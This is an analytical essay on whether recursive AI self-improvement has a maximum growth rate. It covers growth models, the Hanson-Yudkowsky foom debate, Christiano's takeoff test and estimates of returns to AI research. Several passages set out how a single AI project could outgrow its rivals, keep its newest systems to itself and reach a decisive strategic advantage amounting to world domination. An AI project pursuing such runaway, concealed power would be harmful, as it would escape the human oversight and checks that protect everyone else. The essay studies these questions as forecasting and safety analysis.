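# Is there a maximum rate of recursive self-improvement, and what would one mean for the balance of power among AI projects?

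## What would it mean for self-improvement to have a maximum rate?

Recursive self-improvement happens when AI systems help build more capable AI systems, which then contribute more to building their successors. The idea goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than any human at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so it could design a still better one, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Among people who take the idea seriously, some expect each round of improvement to make the next one faster, until the machines reach the limits of physics. Others think some step, such as running an experiment, training a model or building a chip factory, will always take time, so growth will settle at a maximum rate that no amount of extra intelligence can raise. The answer affects how much warning the world would get and whether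 the leader in AI could leave everyone else behind.

Writers use "recursive self-improvement" in a narrow sense and a wide one. Anthropic's essay *When AI builds itself* uses it only for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and says "we are not there yet". Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) applies much the same test, noting that humans still select the research goals, validate the results and oversee the computing infrastructure. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses the wide sense, which covers everything from humans doing almost all of the work to AI doing all of it, and includes cases where the gains quickly fizzle out. The wide sense is better for a question about rates, because improvement can speed up long before humans stop contributing to it.

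In the wide sense, recursive self-improvement is already happening. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, and that a typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The company thinks the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 of its research staff, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much as they would have without AI, and Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower. Anthropic is reporting on itself in all of these figures, and faster programming does not speed up AI development as a whole by the same factor.

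A project, such as Anthropic, is a company, state programme or coalition that develops frontier AI (the most capable systems of the day) as a single actor.

### Growth rates and doubling times

A growth rate is a proportional increase per unit of time. The International Monetary Fund expects the world economy to grow by 3.1% in 2026, after 3.5% in 2025, according to The Korea Times' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). An economy growing 3% a year doubles in about 23 years, while one growing 30% a year doubles in about 2.6 years.

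The usual threshold for "explosive" growth is 30% a year. Davidson (2021), in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, chose it because it is ten times the average pace of the world economy since 1900. His example is electrification, which took from 1880 to 1950 in Britain and the United States and would have taken seven years at ten times the pace. A later review, *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), uses the same threshold but requires world output in a year to exceed 130% of its highest level in any earlier year, so that an economy that is only recovering from a crash does not qualify.

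Annual percentages are awkward when growth is fast, because they depend on how often the growth compounds. A continuous rate avoids this by treating growth as compounding at every instant. Growth of 3% a year is a continuous rate of 0.03 per year, and growth of 30% is a rate of 0.26. Dividing 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) by the rate gives the doubling time in years, so a rate of 0.69 means one doubling a year. Anthropic estimates that the length of task AI models can reliably complete on their own doubles roughly every four months, which is a rate of about 2.1.

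Whether the growth rate changes over time matters even more. The table gives four simple series that all start from 1.

| Kind of growth | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear: add 1 each year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Exponential: double each year | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Superexponential: multiply by 2, then 4, then 8, then 16 | 1 | 2 | 8 | 64 | 1,024 |
| Singular: each doubling takes half as long as the one before | 1 | 1.25 | 1.67 | 2.5 | 5 |

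Linear growth adds the same amount every year, so its growth rate falls. The series doubles in the first year but gains only 25% in the fourth. Exponential growth has a constant rate. Superexponential growth has a rising rate, so each doubling takes less time than the last. Singular growth is superexponential growth that, in the model, reaches infinity at a finite date, which is year 5 in the bottom row. The first doubling in that row takes two and a half years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into the five years.

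The singular row looks the least dramatic of the four for most of its span, and one year before it becomes infinite it has only just caught up with the linear row. A short run of data is therefore a poor guide to which kind of growth is happening. More generally, Ord argues that without strong assumptions about the form of the feedback, measurements over a finite period can neither confirm nor rule out a singularity. He also doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. People who build such models usually believe that the curve fits for a while, perhaps across a huge range of capability, and that something outside the model changes the growth before the predicted singularity.

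### A ceiling, a cap and the rate that growth actually reaches

The word "limit" causes a lot of confusion here because people use it for largely unrelated claims.

A level ceiling is a maximum level of capability or output, at which growth stops. Ord considers several candidates. Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world and would fail to predict chaotic systems. The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows, and the best possible neural network may fall far short of the best possible algorithm. Training data may be missing for some skills. Growth may also stall early because of some weakness in the AI that started it. We can't infer from any of these limits how fast growth would be before it stops.

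A growth cap is the maximum rate at which a process can grow, however large or capable it becomes. Growth can continue forever under a cap, but its rate can't keep rising. A cap of one doubling a year would turn the table's superexponential row into the exponential one, because that row already doubles in its first year. The singular row would follow its original course for about three and a half years, until it reached the cap. It would then double once a year, so it would no longer become infinite at year 5.

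Ord finds a minimum generation time the most plausible cause of a cap, where generation time is how long one full round of the improvement loop takes. If a round can never take less than, say, a month, and each round raises capability by a fixed proportion, growth approaches an exponential. Both conditions are necessary, as the growth rate would keep rising if monthly rounds brought ever larger proportional gains.

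The attained rate is how fast a process actually grows, which may be far below any cap. Suppose the machines in an automated economy could double their number in a year if their owners put all output into building more machines. If the owners instead consume half the output, wait for building permits, and build a few factories that turn out to be useless, doubling takes longer than a year, but the cap is unchanged. The world economy's 3% growth rate is an attained rate. If nobody has grown faster than some rate for a long time, that is weak evidence about the cap, because the cause may be how people spend and organise, which can change.

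A ceiling on progress is easy to confuse with a drop in the attained rate. Anthropic describes a scenario in which "the trend stalls", which it considers unlikely, and offers two main reasons for it. Progress may follow an S-curve, which flattens as it nears a ceiling, or chip factories and power grids may not expand fast enough. A shortage of chips or electricity holds down the attained rate, but the rate can pick up again when new factories and power stations open, so the two reasons lead to very different predictions for ten years later.

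A single process can also run into several limits in turn. Ord thinks the following sequence is quite plausible. AI capability first grows exponentially at the pace of human research. As AI takes over more of the work, the rounds of the loop get shorter and growth becomes superexponential. The rounds then reach their shortest possible length, which caps the growth rate, and capability grows exponentially again at a much higher, machine-speed rate. Later, growth slows and capability levels off at its ceiling. An observer in the superexponential phase would see the growth rate rise month after month and could easily conclude that it had no maximum, even though it would later reach one.

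Growth under a cap can still be fast. Twenty doublings multiply a quantity about a millionfold, and the cap determines how quickly this can happen: 20 months at one doubling a month, 20 years at one doubling a year, about 53 years at 30% a year, and roughly 470 years at the present 3%. We therefore learn very little from knowing that self-improvement has a maximum rate until someone estimates that rate. Ord warns that even a tenfold speed-up with no further acceleration would fit a decade of AI research at human pace into each year, and would bring many of the dangers that people associate with an explosion.

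The ceiling on capability also affects this calculation. If capability can rise only a thousandfold above its present level, there is room for about ten doublings, and a process capped at one doubling a year could use them up in a decade, after which the cap would no longer matter.

### Which quantity has the cap?

"The rate of self-improvement" might refer to the growth rate of AI software, of computing hardware, or of the whole economy, and each may have its own maximum.

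Software improves when researchers, human or artificial, find better algorithms and training methods, and each round of improvement can be short. Ord estimates that designing a better method of pretraining (the long first stage in which a model learns from a mass of data) takes months, while redesigning a scaffold (the surrounding program that lets a model use tools and work through a task) takes seconds. The short rounds change only a small part of the system, though, so he expects their gains to run out quickly if nothing else improves. Hardware is slower: he estimates that developing a successor to the lithography machines that print today's most advanced chips takes decades, although he thinks AI might substantially shorten any of these times. The whole economy also includes mines, power stations, buildings and roads, and it can't double everything faster than it can build the slowest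 necessary part.

Economists draw a related distinction between machines that make more machines and machines that make better ones. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, find that fully automating production alone, so that machines can replicate themselves, would raise the growth rate dramatically. Automating research as well, so that machines can improve themselves, would make the growth rate itself keep rising. The argument about caps is largely about how far it can rise.

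A cap also has to apply to some measurable quantity, and intelligence is a bad candidate because it has no agreed scale. In chess, for example, an Elo rating is essentially the logarithm of a player's underlying strength, where the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds of one beating the other. Chess programs have gained Elo points at a roughly steady pace, which is linear growth in rating but exponential growth in strength, and Ord sees no clear way to decide which description is right. He shows that this kind of change of scale doesn't affect whether there is a singularity. It does change the value of a maximum growth rate, so a claim that intelligence cannot grow by more than 50% a year makes sense only if it specifies a scale.

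Chips, operations per second and tonnes of steel are easier to measure, because anyone can count them. Economic output is harder, but has established statistics. For software, modellers often avoid measuring intelligence and instead track efficiency, the amount of AI work that a given amount of computing yields. They can count this too, but Ord points out that an explosion in efficiency is not the same as an explosion in intelligence, because a project might end up with a vast number of AI researchers that take little computing to run but are individually no cleverer than before.

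Claims about a maximum rate are therefore best supported for physical production and for the economy as a whole. A bounded-growth economy is a world economy whose growth rate has a cap. It may be growing at that cap or, as with the consumers and their useless factories, well below it.

### Why the maximum matters for power

Suppose that one project is twice as capable as its nearest rival, on an agreed scale, and that both double in capability every year. After ten years each has grown about a thousandfold, and the leader is still twice as capable. If the rival instead doubles every two years, the leader is 64 times as capable after ten years. The proportional gap stays the same if both grow at the same rate, widens if the leader grows faster, and closes if the rival does.

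The fear is that recursive self-improvement makes the rates unequal, because the better AI does the better research. Ord expects it to widen the capability gap between a leading system and a rival only a few months behind, and so to make a winner-take-all outcome more likely. The most extreme outcome would be a decisive strategic advantage, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) for a lead large enough to allow complete world domination. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage*, what counts as one depends on the situation, so no fixed multiple of capability defines it. For example, a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Domination may also require much more than the power to destroy, since the dominant party might have to be safe from every present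 and future attack.

A growth cap that applies to every project and to the rest of the economy would keep any project from outgrowing the rest, provided that the others actually reach the cap. A project that starts with 1% of world output and grows as fast as everyone else still has 1% a century later. If it grows by 30% a year while the rest of the world grows by 3%, it produces as much as the rest of the world in about twenty years.

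## Is recursive self-improvement different from the exponential growth the economy already has?

People already use computers to design better computers, and the profits from one generation of technology pay for research on the next. Even with many feedback loops like these, the world economy grows by only about 3% a year, so it isn't obvious why AI that improves AI should lead to much faster growth. The best-known debate about this is between Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who expects a sudden explosion in one place, and Robin Hanson, an economist who doesn't. It began in November 2008 as a series of blog posts, which later became a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). They disagreed about how fast improvement could become and about whether the speed-up would happen inside one project or across the whole economy, two questions that are easy to confuse.

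### The gap in Good's argument

I. J. Good thought that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once a machine could design better machines than its makers could. A machine that designs better than every engineer can presumably improve on what the engineers built. But "unquestionably" is harder to defend, because the argument doesn't establish how much better the next machine would be or how long it would take to build.

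According to Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), the philosopher David Chalmers called the missing premise the "proportionality thesis". It holds that an increase in a designer's intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. Without that premise, progress could be very slow even if every machine could design a smarter one. Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) gives an example in which the speed of improvement rises only with the logarithm of intelligence. Intelligence then grows roughly as T log T over a time T, which is barely faster than linear growth. If T increased tenfold, from 100 to 1,000, intelligence would increase only about fifteenfold.

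The centre's post draws this pattern from chess and finds it very plausible that designing machines is similar. Yudkowsky accepts that exponentially more computing power gives a fixed chess program only linear gains in search depth and, it seems, in Elo rating. But chess programs also improve. IBM's Deep Blue had a rating of around 2,700 on 11.8 billion operations per second, while the later Deep Rybka 3 reached 3,202 on 2.4 billion, about a fifth of the computing power. The returns to adding hardware are therefore a poor guide to the returns to improving the software.

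### Yudkowsky: human brains never improved

Yudkowsky's main argument is that farmers, scientists and engineers built on each other's discoveries for thousands of years, but could not use them to enlarge their brains, speed up their neurons or rewrite the algorithms those neurons run. An AI could do the equivalent of all three. He therefore expects its growth curve to rise sharply above the one that human civilisation has followed, a break informally called "foom".

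His example uses the version of Moore's law in which computing speed doubles every 18 months. Human researchers thinking at a constant speed produced that trend. If the researchers were instead programs running on the computers they design, the first doubling would still take 18 months. They would then think twice as fast, so the next doubling would take 9 months, the one after that 4.5, and so on. These times add up to 36 months, at which point speed would become infinite.

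In the continuous version, let t be calendar time and y the time that the researchers experience. Computing speed grows as e^y, and the researchers experience time at that speed, so dy/dt = e^y. The solution is y = −log(c − t), where the constant c depends on the starting point, and y becomes infinite when t reaches c. With a doubling every 18 months of experienced time, this happens after about 26 months. This is earlier than in the step-by-step version because the researchers benefit from each small gain immediately.

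Yudkowsky doesn't believe these numbers, but he uses them to argue that faster researchers should push progress above the old trend unless chips become harder to improve exactly as fast as the researchers speed up. The inventor Ray Kurzweil once suggested to him that this might happen, but Yudkowsky saw no reason why it should. The example assumes that thinking is the only part of research that takes time. A chip factory takes just as long to build when its designers think quickly, and Yudkowsky notes that the designers may also need faster tools and sensors.

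He uses evolution as evidence that intelligence has good returns. Humans have about four times the cortical volume of chimpanzees, and he thinks they get far more than four times the practical benefit. Natural selection also didn't need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as it had needed to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, as one might expect if each gain were much harder than the last. I would put limited weight on this comparison, though there is no better one, because it covers only one lineage and nobody has a scale for the practical benefit of a brain. Hanson, by contrast, thinks humans overtook other primates because their brains let them pass innovations on to each other, which would make human success an example of many minds sharing their gains.

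Yudkowsky's most useful analogy is the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Each fission released neutrons, which caused further fissions.

The reaction's growth depended on k, the average number of new fissions that each fission caused. The reaction grows exponentially when k is above 1 and dies out when it is below 1. Fermi's reactor ran at k = 1.0006 and doubled every two minutes. It was that slow because 0.6% of the neutrons came out after a delay, and the reaction couldn't grow without them. With the same k from immediate ("prompt") neutrons alone, it would have doubled every tenth of a second, about 1,200 times as fast. The gain per round would have been the same, but each round would have been shorter.

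Yudkowsky uses k as a metaphor for the return on reinvested intelligence and describes three scenarios. In a "fizzle", k is below 1 and each improvement leads to smaller ones until progress stops. In "combustion", k is slightly above 1, as it seems to have been for the world economy, and AI gradually raises the growth rate of everything. In an "explosion", k is well above 1 even for quick improvements, such as rewriting software or buying or stealing access to more computers, which don't have to wait for new chip factories. He attributes the combustion view roughly to Hanson but notes that Hanson hasn't confirmed the description.

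### Hanson: everything already helps to improve everything

Hanson opened the debate with an imaginary company called UberTool, which has found a set of tools that are good for improving one another. It plans to improve them in secret until its costs are low enough for it to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this could work. He argued that loops in which tools help improve other tools are common, but that favourable runs of mutual improvement usually end quickly. By his account, no more than three in human history have substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

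Hanson's real example was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools for thinking. Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext in 1968, and used its own tools to build better ones. By the early 1970s he had lost most of his funding and the team had dispersed. Hanson doubts that a glimpse of modern software would have helped Engelbart much, because useful tools also need thousands of small insights that accumulate across a large community of builders and users.

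Yudkowsky replied that the important difference was "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own improvement. Hanson wasn't sure he understood the term, and saw no reason why AIs should accumulate advantages more easily than human teams of toolmakers. Engelbart's tools helped his engineers but didn't change their brains, so his failure is weak evidence about AI that does the research itself. It is better evidence about AI that only assists, because the rest of the work can limit overall progress.

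Hanson also doubts that intelligence is a single thing that a project could improve. He regards it as a name for being good at many mental tasks, each of which needs its own methods. In 2011 he mocked the opposite view as a "betterness explosion". He argued that a comprehensive theory of intelligence would be much like a comprehensive theory of how to make anything better, which is unlikely to give its owner great power. The comparison is a little unfair, since intelligence could be narrower than "betterness" and still have general mechanisms behind it. But it does show that believers in foom need to explain what the project would discover.

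In the 2023 interview *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*, Hanson pointed out that any corporation is already a superintelligence of sorts, far more capable than one person and able to improve itself, but only slowly. People use code to improve code and warehouses, along with whatever other methods work. Investors move money to wherever improvement is cheapest, until an extra dollar earns about the same everywhere, after allowing for risk. The growth we see is the result of all this effort. To grow enormously faster, one project would have to find a much easier way of doing something important, one that everyone else has missed.

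Hanson argues for ordinary economic growth over foom, but he accepts that the world as a whole can accelerate. *Value Explosions Are Rare* treats the whole world as a key exception to his rule that improvements rarely set off explosions, because improving all the little things tends to make further improvement easier, though he wishes he had a better model of why. He has also predicted that machine intelligence could cut the doubling time of the world economy to between a month and a year, which would make growth at least twenty times as fast as it is today. His disagreement with Yudkowsky is largely about whether one project could achieve such growth alone.

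### Christiano: the world speeds up first

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made the best-known modern case for a gradual "takeoff", the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argues for a continuous acceleration across the economy rather than a breakthrough within a small group. He reasons that before anyone builds an AI that is superb at improving itself, someone will have built one that is slightly worse. That AI would already transform the world, producing growth almost as fast and military capabilities almost as great. A project that reached the superb version would therefore face rivals, customers and armies that already had something close to it.

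Christiano's test for a "slow" takeoff, quoted in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, is whether world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one requires 100%, so even a slow takeoff would be extremely fast by ordinary standards. He expects a slow takeoff but gave a fast one about a one-in-three chance.

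The test does not distinguish growth with a cap from growth without one. Output on a singular curve could double in eight years, then four, then two, then one, and so on to infinity, and still pass the test easily. On a smooth curve of this kind, Christiano is right as long as each doubling takes at least a quarter as long as the one before. If growth were capped below one doubling a year, the one-year doubling would never come and nobody could complete the test.

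Yudkowsky expects the sequence to break down because the fastest improvements can occur inside a project before earlier AI has spread through the economy. A program can rewrite software much faster than companies can reorganise and build factories, so world output could look ordinary until very late. He also cites chimpanzees, whose brains are in many respects only slightly worse than ours but who never industrialised at all. Christiano answers that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for their ability to develop technology, whereas AI companies try to make every version useful. He seems right about the companies' aims, but those aims don't guarantee that usefulness will rise smoothly as the technology improves.

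### Were human researchers the slow part?

Steady past growth would support a growth cap only if whatever kept growth steady will still be there once AI does the research. Epoch AI, a research institute, describes two possible causes. One, associated with the economist Charles Jones, is a shortage of researchers, which a large population of AI researchers would remove. The other, associated with Joseph Schumpeter, is that innovators need a temporary monopoly, through a patent or a trade secret, to recover their costs. Innovations therefore have to come far enough apart for each to be worth making.

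The Schumpeterian brake would slow AI companies that must earn back the cost of each model before a better one replaces it. It is much weaker for a project that uses the improved AI for its own research, and a state programme may not try to recover its costs at all. The brake therefore limits the rate that projects reach under particular incentives, but it isn't a growth cap.

Yudkowsky observes that Intel had to invest exponentially more researcher-hours and money to keep computing power growing exponentially, although computing power doubled faster than the investment did. He has in mind a feedback loop in which AI replaces the researchers, so that better chips supply more and faster research labour. But spending on factories rose along with spending on researchers, so we can't tell from the chip industry's record alone how much faster chips would have improved if research had sped up without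 factory spending growing any faster.

Past growth therefore doesn't establish that human researchers were the only slow input, or that growth has a cap. Hanson himself reads economic history as a sequence of exponential eras, each faster than the last, and an economist in 1600 who took the prevailing rate for a maximum would have been wrong. *Explosive growth from AI automation* concludes that explosive growth is plausible if AI can broadly substitute for human labour, but that high confidence in it is unwarranted. The open questions include physical bottlenecks in production and how strictly governments regulate.

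### Can a project use the world's gains and keep its own?

Yudkowsky raised an objection to his own view: if knowledge makes it easier to produce more knowledge, the most advanced country should keep pulling ahead. His answer is that knowledge crosses borders. When he was writing, China was growing by about 8% a year and Australia by 3%, because China could easily import what others had discovered. By contrast, early humans did pull ahead of chimpanzees, because their genetic improvements never entered the chimpanzee gene pool.

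Whether AI projects resemble countries or species depends largely on how readily advances spread among them. According to Hanson, leaks, shared standards and dependence on common suppliers keep competitors close, while the leader gets further ahead when resources are unequal or designs depend on a few crucial choices. He thinks information leaked much more readily in the farming and industrial transitions than in the early history of life, when our form of life seems to have eliminated every other. He takes the greater leakage as a good sign for the future.

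Projects also have a commercial reason to share, since an innovation may be worth much more when sold to thousands of users than when only its inventor uses it. A project that hides everything gives up this income and the improvements that customers would have suggested. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* points out that with trade, the relevant unit of growth becomes the combined economy of the trading partners.

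But a project can trade without sharing everything. It could sell last year's AI, use the income to buy chips and electricity, and keep this year's AI for its own research. The rest of the world has leverage too, because a supplier of scarce chips could raise its prices and collect much of the project's gain, or refuse to sell. So Hanson is right that a project can't easily cut itself off from the economy and still grow quickly. But the project and the economy needn't grow at the same rate, because the project may be able to buy nearly everything it needs while withholding its newest AI, which is what its rivals need most.

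Faster self-improvement also gives rivals less time to copy it. Yudkowsky gives an example he considers too extreme even for him, in which a simple trick produces superintelligence five seconds after someone finds it. Rivals are unlikely to find the same trick in that time, and the finder has no reason to sell it. But he concedes that open-source chess programs improved faster because their developers shared ideas. This made him take the distributed scenario more seriously, though he still thought a local explosion more likely.

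Even an intelligence explosion distributed across many AI projects might leave most people behind. If the projects trade improvements with one another, they might all keep pace, but humans can't install a better algorithm in their brains. Yudkowsky compares humans to a poor country whose laws keep out foreign investment.

### What would prove each of them wrong?

If AI took over nearly all AI research and improvement still followed its old exponential trend, that would be strong evidence against Yudkowsky's view. We can't test this yet, because people still choose the research goals and check the results. In support of his view, he can cite the fourfold gain in output that Anthropic's staff estimate they get from AI, while world growth is still about 3%. He would expect early acceleration inside a project to have no visible effect on the world economy, but the same is true of any new technology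 that starts in a small industry.

Hanson would be wrong if a project with a tiny share of the world's resources began to improve faster than everyone else combined, especially if it did so through a few insights that it kept secret. Nothing like this has happened. Anthropic says that chip factories and power grids could stall progress, which fits Hanson's view that a project depends on many other industries. His idea that each mental task needs its own methods has held up less well, because developers now train general-purpose models that can program, translate and answer scientific questions.

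Christiano would be wrong if world output doubled within a year before it had completed a four-year doubling. Neither doubling is close. For 2025 and 2026 to be the first half of a four-year doubling, output would have to grow by about 37% in each of the next two years. The sooner very powerful AI arrives, the less time there is for a four-year doubling to finish first, so anyone who expects it within a few years has a reason to bet against Christiano, even if each version of AI is only slightly better than the last.

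## When does the feedback accelerate, and when does it fade?

Growth economics has a counterpart to the k in Yudkowsky's reactor analogy. Researchers can in principle measure it, and since 2025 several groups have tried to estimate it for AI. Their central estimates are close to the threshold between accelerating and fading growth, with wide uncertainty on both sides.

### The basic equation

Let A be the level of AI software, measured for instance by its efficiency. The simplest model of self-improvement is

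dA/dt = kA^r

where dA/dt is the speed at which A rises, k is a constant that sets the pace, and r is the feedback strength. A 1% rise in A makes A rise about r% faster. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, kA^(r−1), which behaves in one of three ways.

If r is below 1, the growth rate falls as A rises, so improvement never stops but each doubling takes longer than the last. If r is exactly 1, the growth rate stays at k and growth is exponential. If r is above 1, the growth rate rises with A and growth is singular, meaning that A would reach infinity in a finite time.

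The linear, exponential and singular rows of the earlier table are this equation with the feedback strength r at 0, 1 and 2. The superexponential row doesn't fit any single value of r, because its feedback strength starts above 1 and falls towards 1 without reaching it. So the growth rate can keep rising forever without a singularity, but only if the feedback weakens. A cap on the growth rate also requires r to come down to 1 soon enough that the rate stops rising.

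### Where the feedback strength comes from

Charles Jones proposed a more detailed equation in 1995, and most work on AI research now starts from it:

dA/dt = δL^λA^(1−β)

L is the amount of research labour and δ is a constant. The other two symbols represent the two ways in which research produces less than its funders hope.

The exponent λ, which is between 0 and 1, accounts for duplicated effort. A second factory doubles output by making the same goods as the first. But Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that a second research team adds almost nothing if it makes the same discovery as the first. If λ is 0.6, doubling the researchers makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast.

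The exponent β represents ideas getting harder to find. Researchers can make each discovery only once, and they tend to make the easy ones first. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives the example of removing duplicated text from training data, an easy improvement that nobody can make a second time.

With a fixed number of human researchers, the feedback strength is 1−β. That is below 1 whenever ideas get harder to find, so progress fades. Industries have avoided this by hiring. If research labour grows at a steady rate n, the growth rate of A settles at λn/β, where the extra researchers exactly offset the extra difficulty. We should therefore expect steady growth from a field that keeps adding researchers, and we don't need a growth cap to explain it.

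The ratio λ/β, called the return to research, is the number of times the technology doubles when cumulative research (all effective research done so far) doubles once.

Now suppose that AI does all the research. The amount of research labour is then L = C·A, where C is the amount of computing power and A is the labour that each unit of it supplies. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δC^λA^(1+λ−β)

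The feedback strength has risen from 1−β to 1+λ−β, because better software now supplies more researchers. It is above 1 if λ is larger than β, or equivalently if the return to research is above 1. The table shows three cases. In each, the first doubling takes six months and computing power is fixed.

| | Accelerating | Balanced | Fading |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ (duplicated effort) | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
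| β (ideas getting harder to find) | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Feedback strength, 1+λ−β | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Return to research, λ/β | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 |
| First four doublings, in months | 6, 5.2, 4.5, 4.0 | 6, 6, 6, 6 | 6, 6.9, 7.9, 9.1 |
| Time to improve about a thousandfold | 35 months | 60 months | 121 months |

In the accelerating case, each doubling takes 87% as long as the one before, and A becomes infinite after about 46 months. In the fading case, each doubling takes 15% longer than the one before. The two cases look fairly similar at first. After two years, the accelerating software has doubled just over five times and the fading software just over three.

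More computing power speeds up all three cases but doesn't move any of them to another column. Doubling C makes progress about 1.5 times as fast at every level of A, but the fading case still fades. A project with a huge data centre could therefore improve very quickly even with a feedback strength below 1, while a project with less computing power could be accelerating from a slow start.

### How large is the return to software research?

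The best-known attempt to put numbers into this model is Eth and Davidson's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). It examines what would happen if AI could do every task in AI research while the amount of computer hardware stayed the same. They call progress that keeps accelerating under those conditions a "software intelligence explosion".

They explain the threshold with AI researchers who write papers. When software efficiency doubles, the same hardware can run twice as many researchers. If the next doubling needs three times as many papers as the last, it takes 1.5 times as long. If it needs only 1.5 times as many, it takes three quarters as long. At the threshold, it needs exactly twice as many papers and takes the same time.

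They estimate the return by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast the research behind it has grown. Most of their figures come from Epoch AI, which used the number of researchers in a field as a proxy for research effort. The central estimate for image recognition is 1.4, with a 5th to 95th percentile range of 0.8 to 2.4. Estimates for other fields range from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve a standard class of logic problem, with linear programming at 1.1 and the data efficiency of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) at 1.6. They get about 4 for algorithms in general, because efficiency rose by a median of 28% a year while the supply of programmers grew by roughly 7%.

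Eth and Davidson then adjust these figures. They allow up to a factor of two for gains outside the training algorithm, such as better scaffolds, and plausibly another factor of two for new abilities that efficiency statistics miss. Their best guess is then about 1 to 4. But all the measured progress happened while computing power was growing, and some of it may have depended on running more and larger experiments. Eth and Davidson therefore cut the range to about 0.5 to 2 for a world with fixed hardware. These adjustments are judgements, and they are large enough to determine whether the feedback fades or accelerates.

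They still consider an explosion "at least decently likely", and they point out that progress could be fast even if it fizzles. AI able to do all the research might do the work of millions of top researchers, which could cut the doubling time of software from about six months to one or two. If the first doubling takes one month, a return of 0.7 makes each doubling take 35% longer than the last, yet software would still improve about thirtyfold in the first year. With the same start and a return of 2, the top of their range, each doubling would take about 71% as long as the last, and software in the model would reach an infinite level after about 100 days.

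Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* describes a later simulation that also holds computing power fixed but gives less extreme results. The paper concludes that AI progress averaged over a year could easily be more than three times as fast as recent progress and might be more than ten times as fast. It rules out thirty times as fast unless there is a major change of paradigm.

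Training time is another obstacle. The most powerful models take months to train, and a project can't use a new model for research until training ends. Eth and Davidson expect projects to spend part of each efficiency gain on shorter training. With a thirtyfold gain, for example, a project could cut training to a third of its length and have a tenfold gain left for making the system larger. They conclude that retraining would probably delay an explosion rather than prevent it. This conclusion depends on training runs continuing to get shorter.

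Tadepalli, an economist at the research organisation GovAI, objects to treating AI labour as one quantity. In the standard model, enough copies of a weak AI can replace a strong one, as if enough first-year students could replace a brilliant researcher. He separates efficiency (how much research a unit of computing does on the tasks AI can already perform) from capability (the share of research tasks that AI can perform). If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit the pace of research. If only capability improves, the same computing power must be spread over more and more tasks. Sustained acceleration therefore requires returns above 1 on both.

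His central estimates are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, with a 95% interval for efficiency of 0.45 to 2.52. Growth accelerates in 49% of his simulations. Better data on how fast efficiency improves would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than all his other inputs combined. His model doesn't require AI to take over the last research task, as long as the share left to humans shrinks fast enough. The model leaves out the computing power used for experiments and training, so 49% isn't a forecast for the whole system.

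### Can more thinking replace experiments?

A million AI researchers might all need the same chips to test their ideas. If every useful idea needs a large experiment, research can go no faster than the experiments, however many researchers there are. But extra researchers remain useful if careful thought can make the experiments better designed, smaller or fewer.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out how each possibility affects the threshold. If labour can readily replace computing power, the condition is still λ > β. If the two are complements, so that each is of little use without the other, a fixed stock of computing power caps research effort. The feedback strength then falls back towards 1−β, as if the number of AI researchers had stopped growing, and progress fades unless ideas get easier to find.

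In the case between these two, only labour's share of the research effort counts. If computing power accounts for two thirds of that effort, λ in the table's accelerating column counts as 0.2 instead of 0.6. That is less than the β of 0.4, so the feedback fades instead of accelerating. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) makes a similar adjustment. According to an automatic summary of the article on the Effective Altruism Forum, the adjustment cut the return to research about threefold, to below 1.

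Whitfill and Wu tried to find out which case applies using data from 2014 to 2024 on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek. Computing became much cheaper relative to salaries over that period. If companies respond by shifting their budgets towards computing, it looks like a substitute for labour. The standard measure is the elasticity of substitution, which is above 1 for substitutes and below 1 for complements. Whitfill and Wu estimated it at 2.58, well inside the range where an explosion is possible.

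Then they counted experiments instead of raw computing power. Frontier models have grown so quickly that an experiment at close to full scale has become more expensive, even though each operation has become cheaper. On this measure the estimate was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would make experiments and labour perfect complements. This version of the analysis therefore practically rules out an explosion, while the version based on raw computing power allows one.

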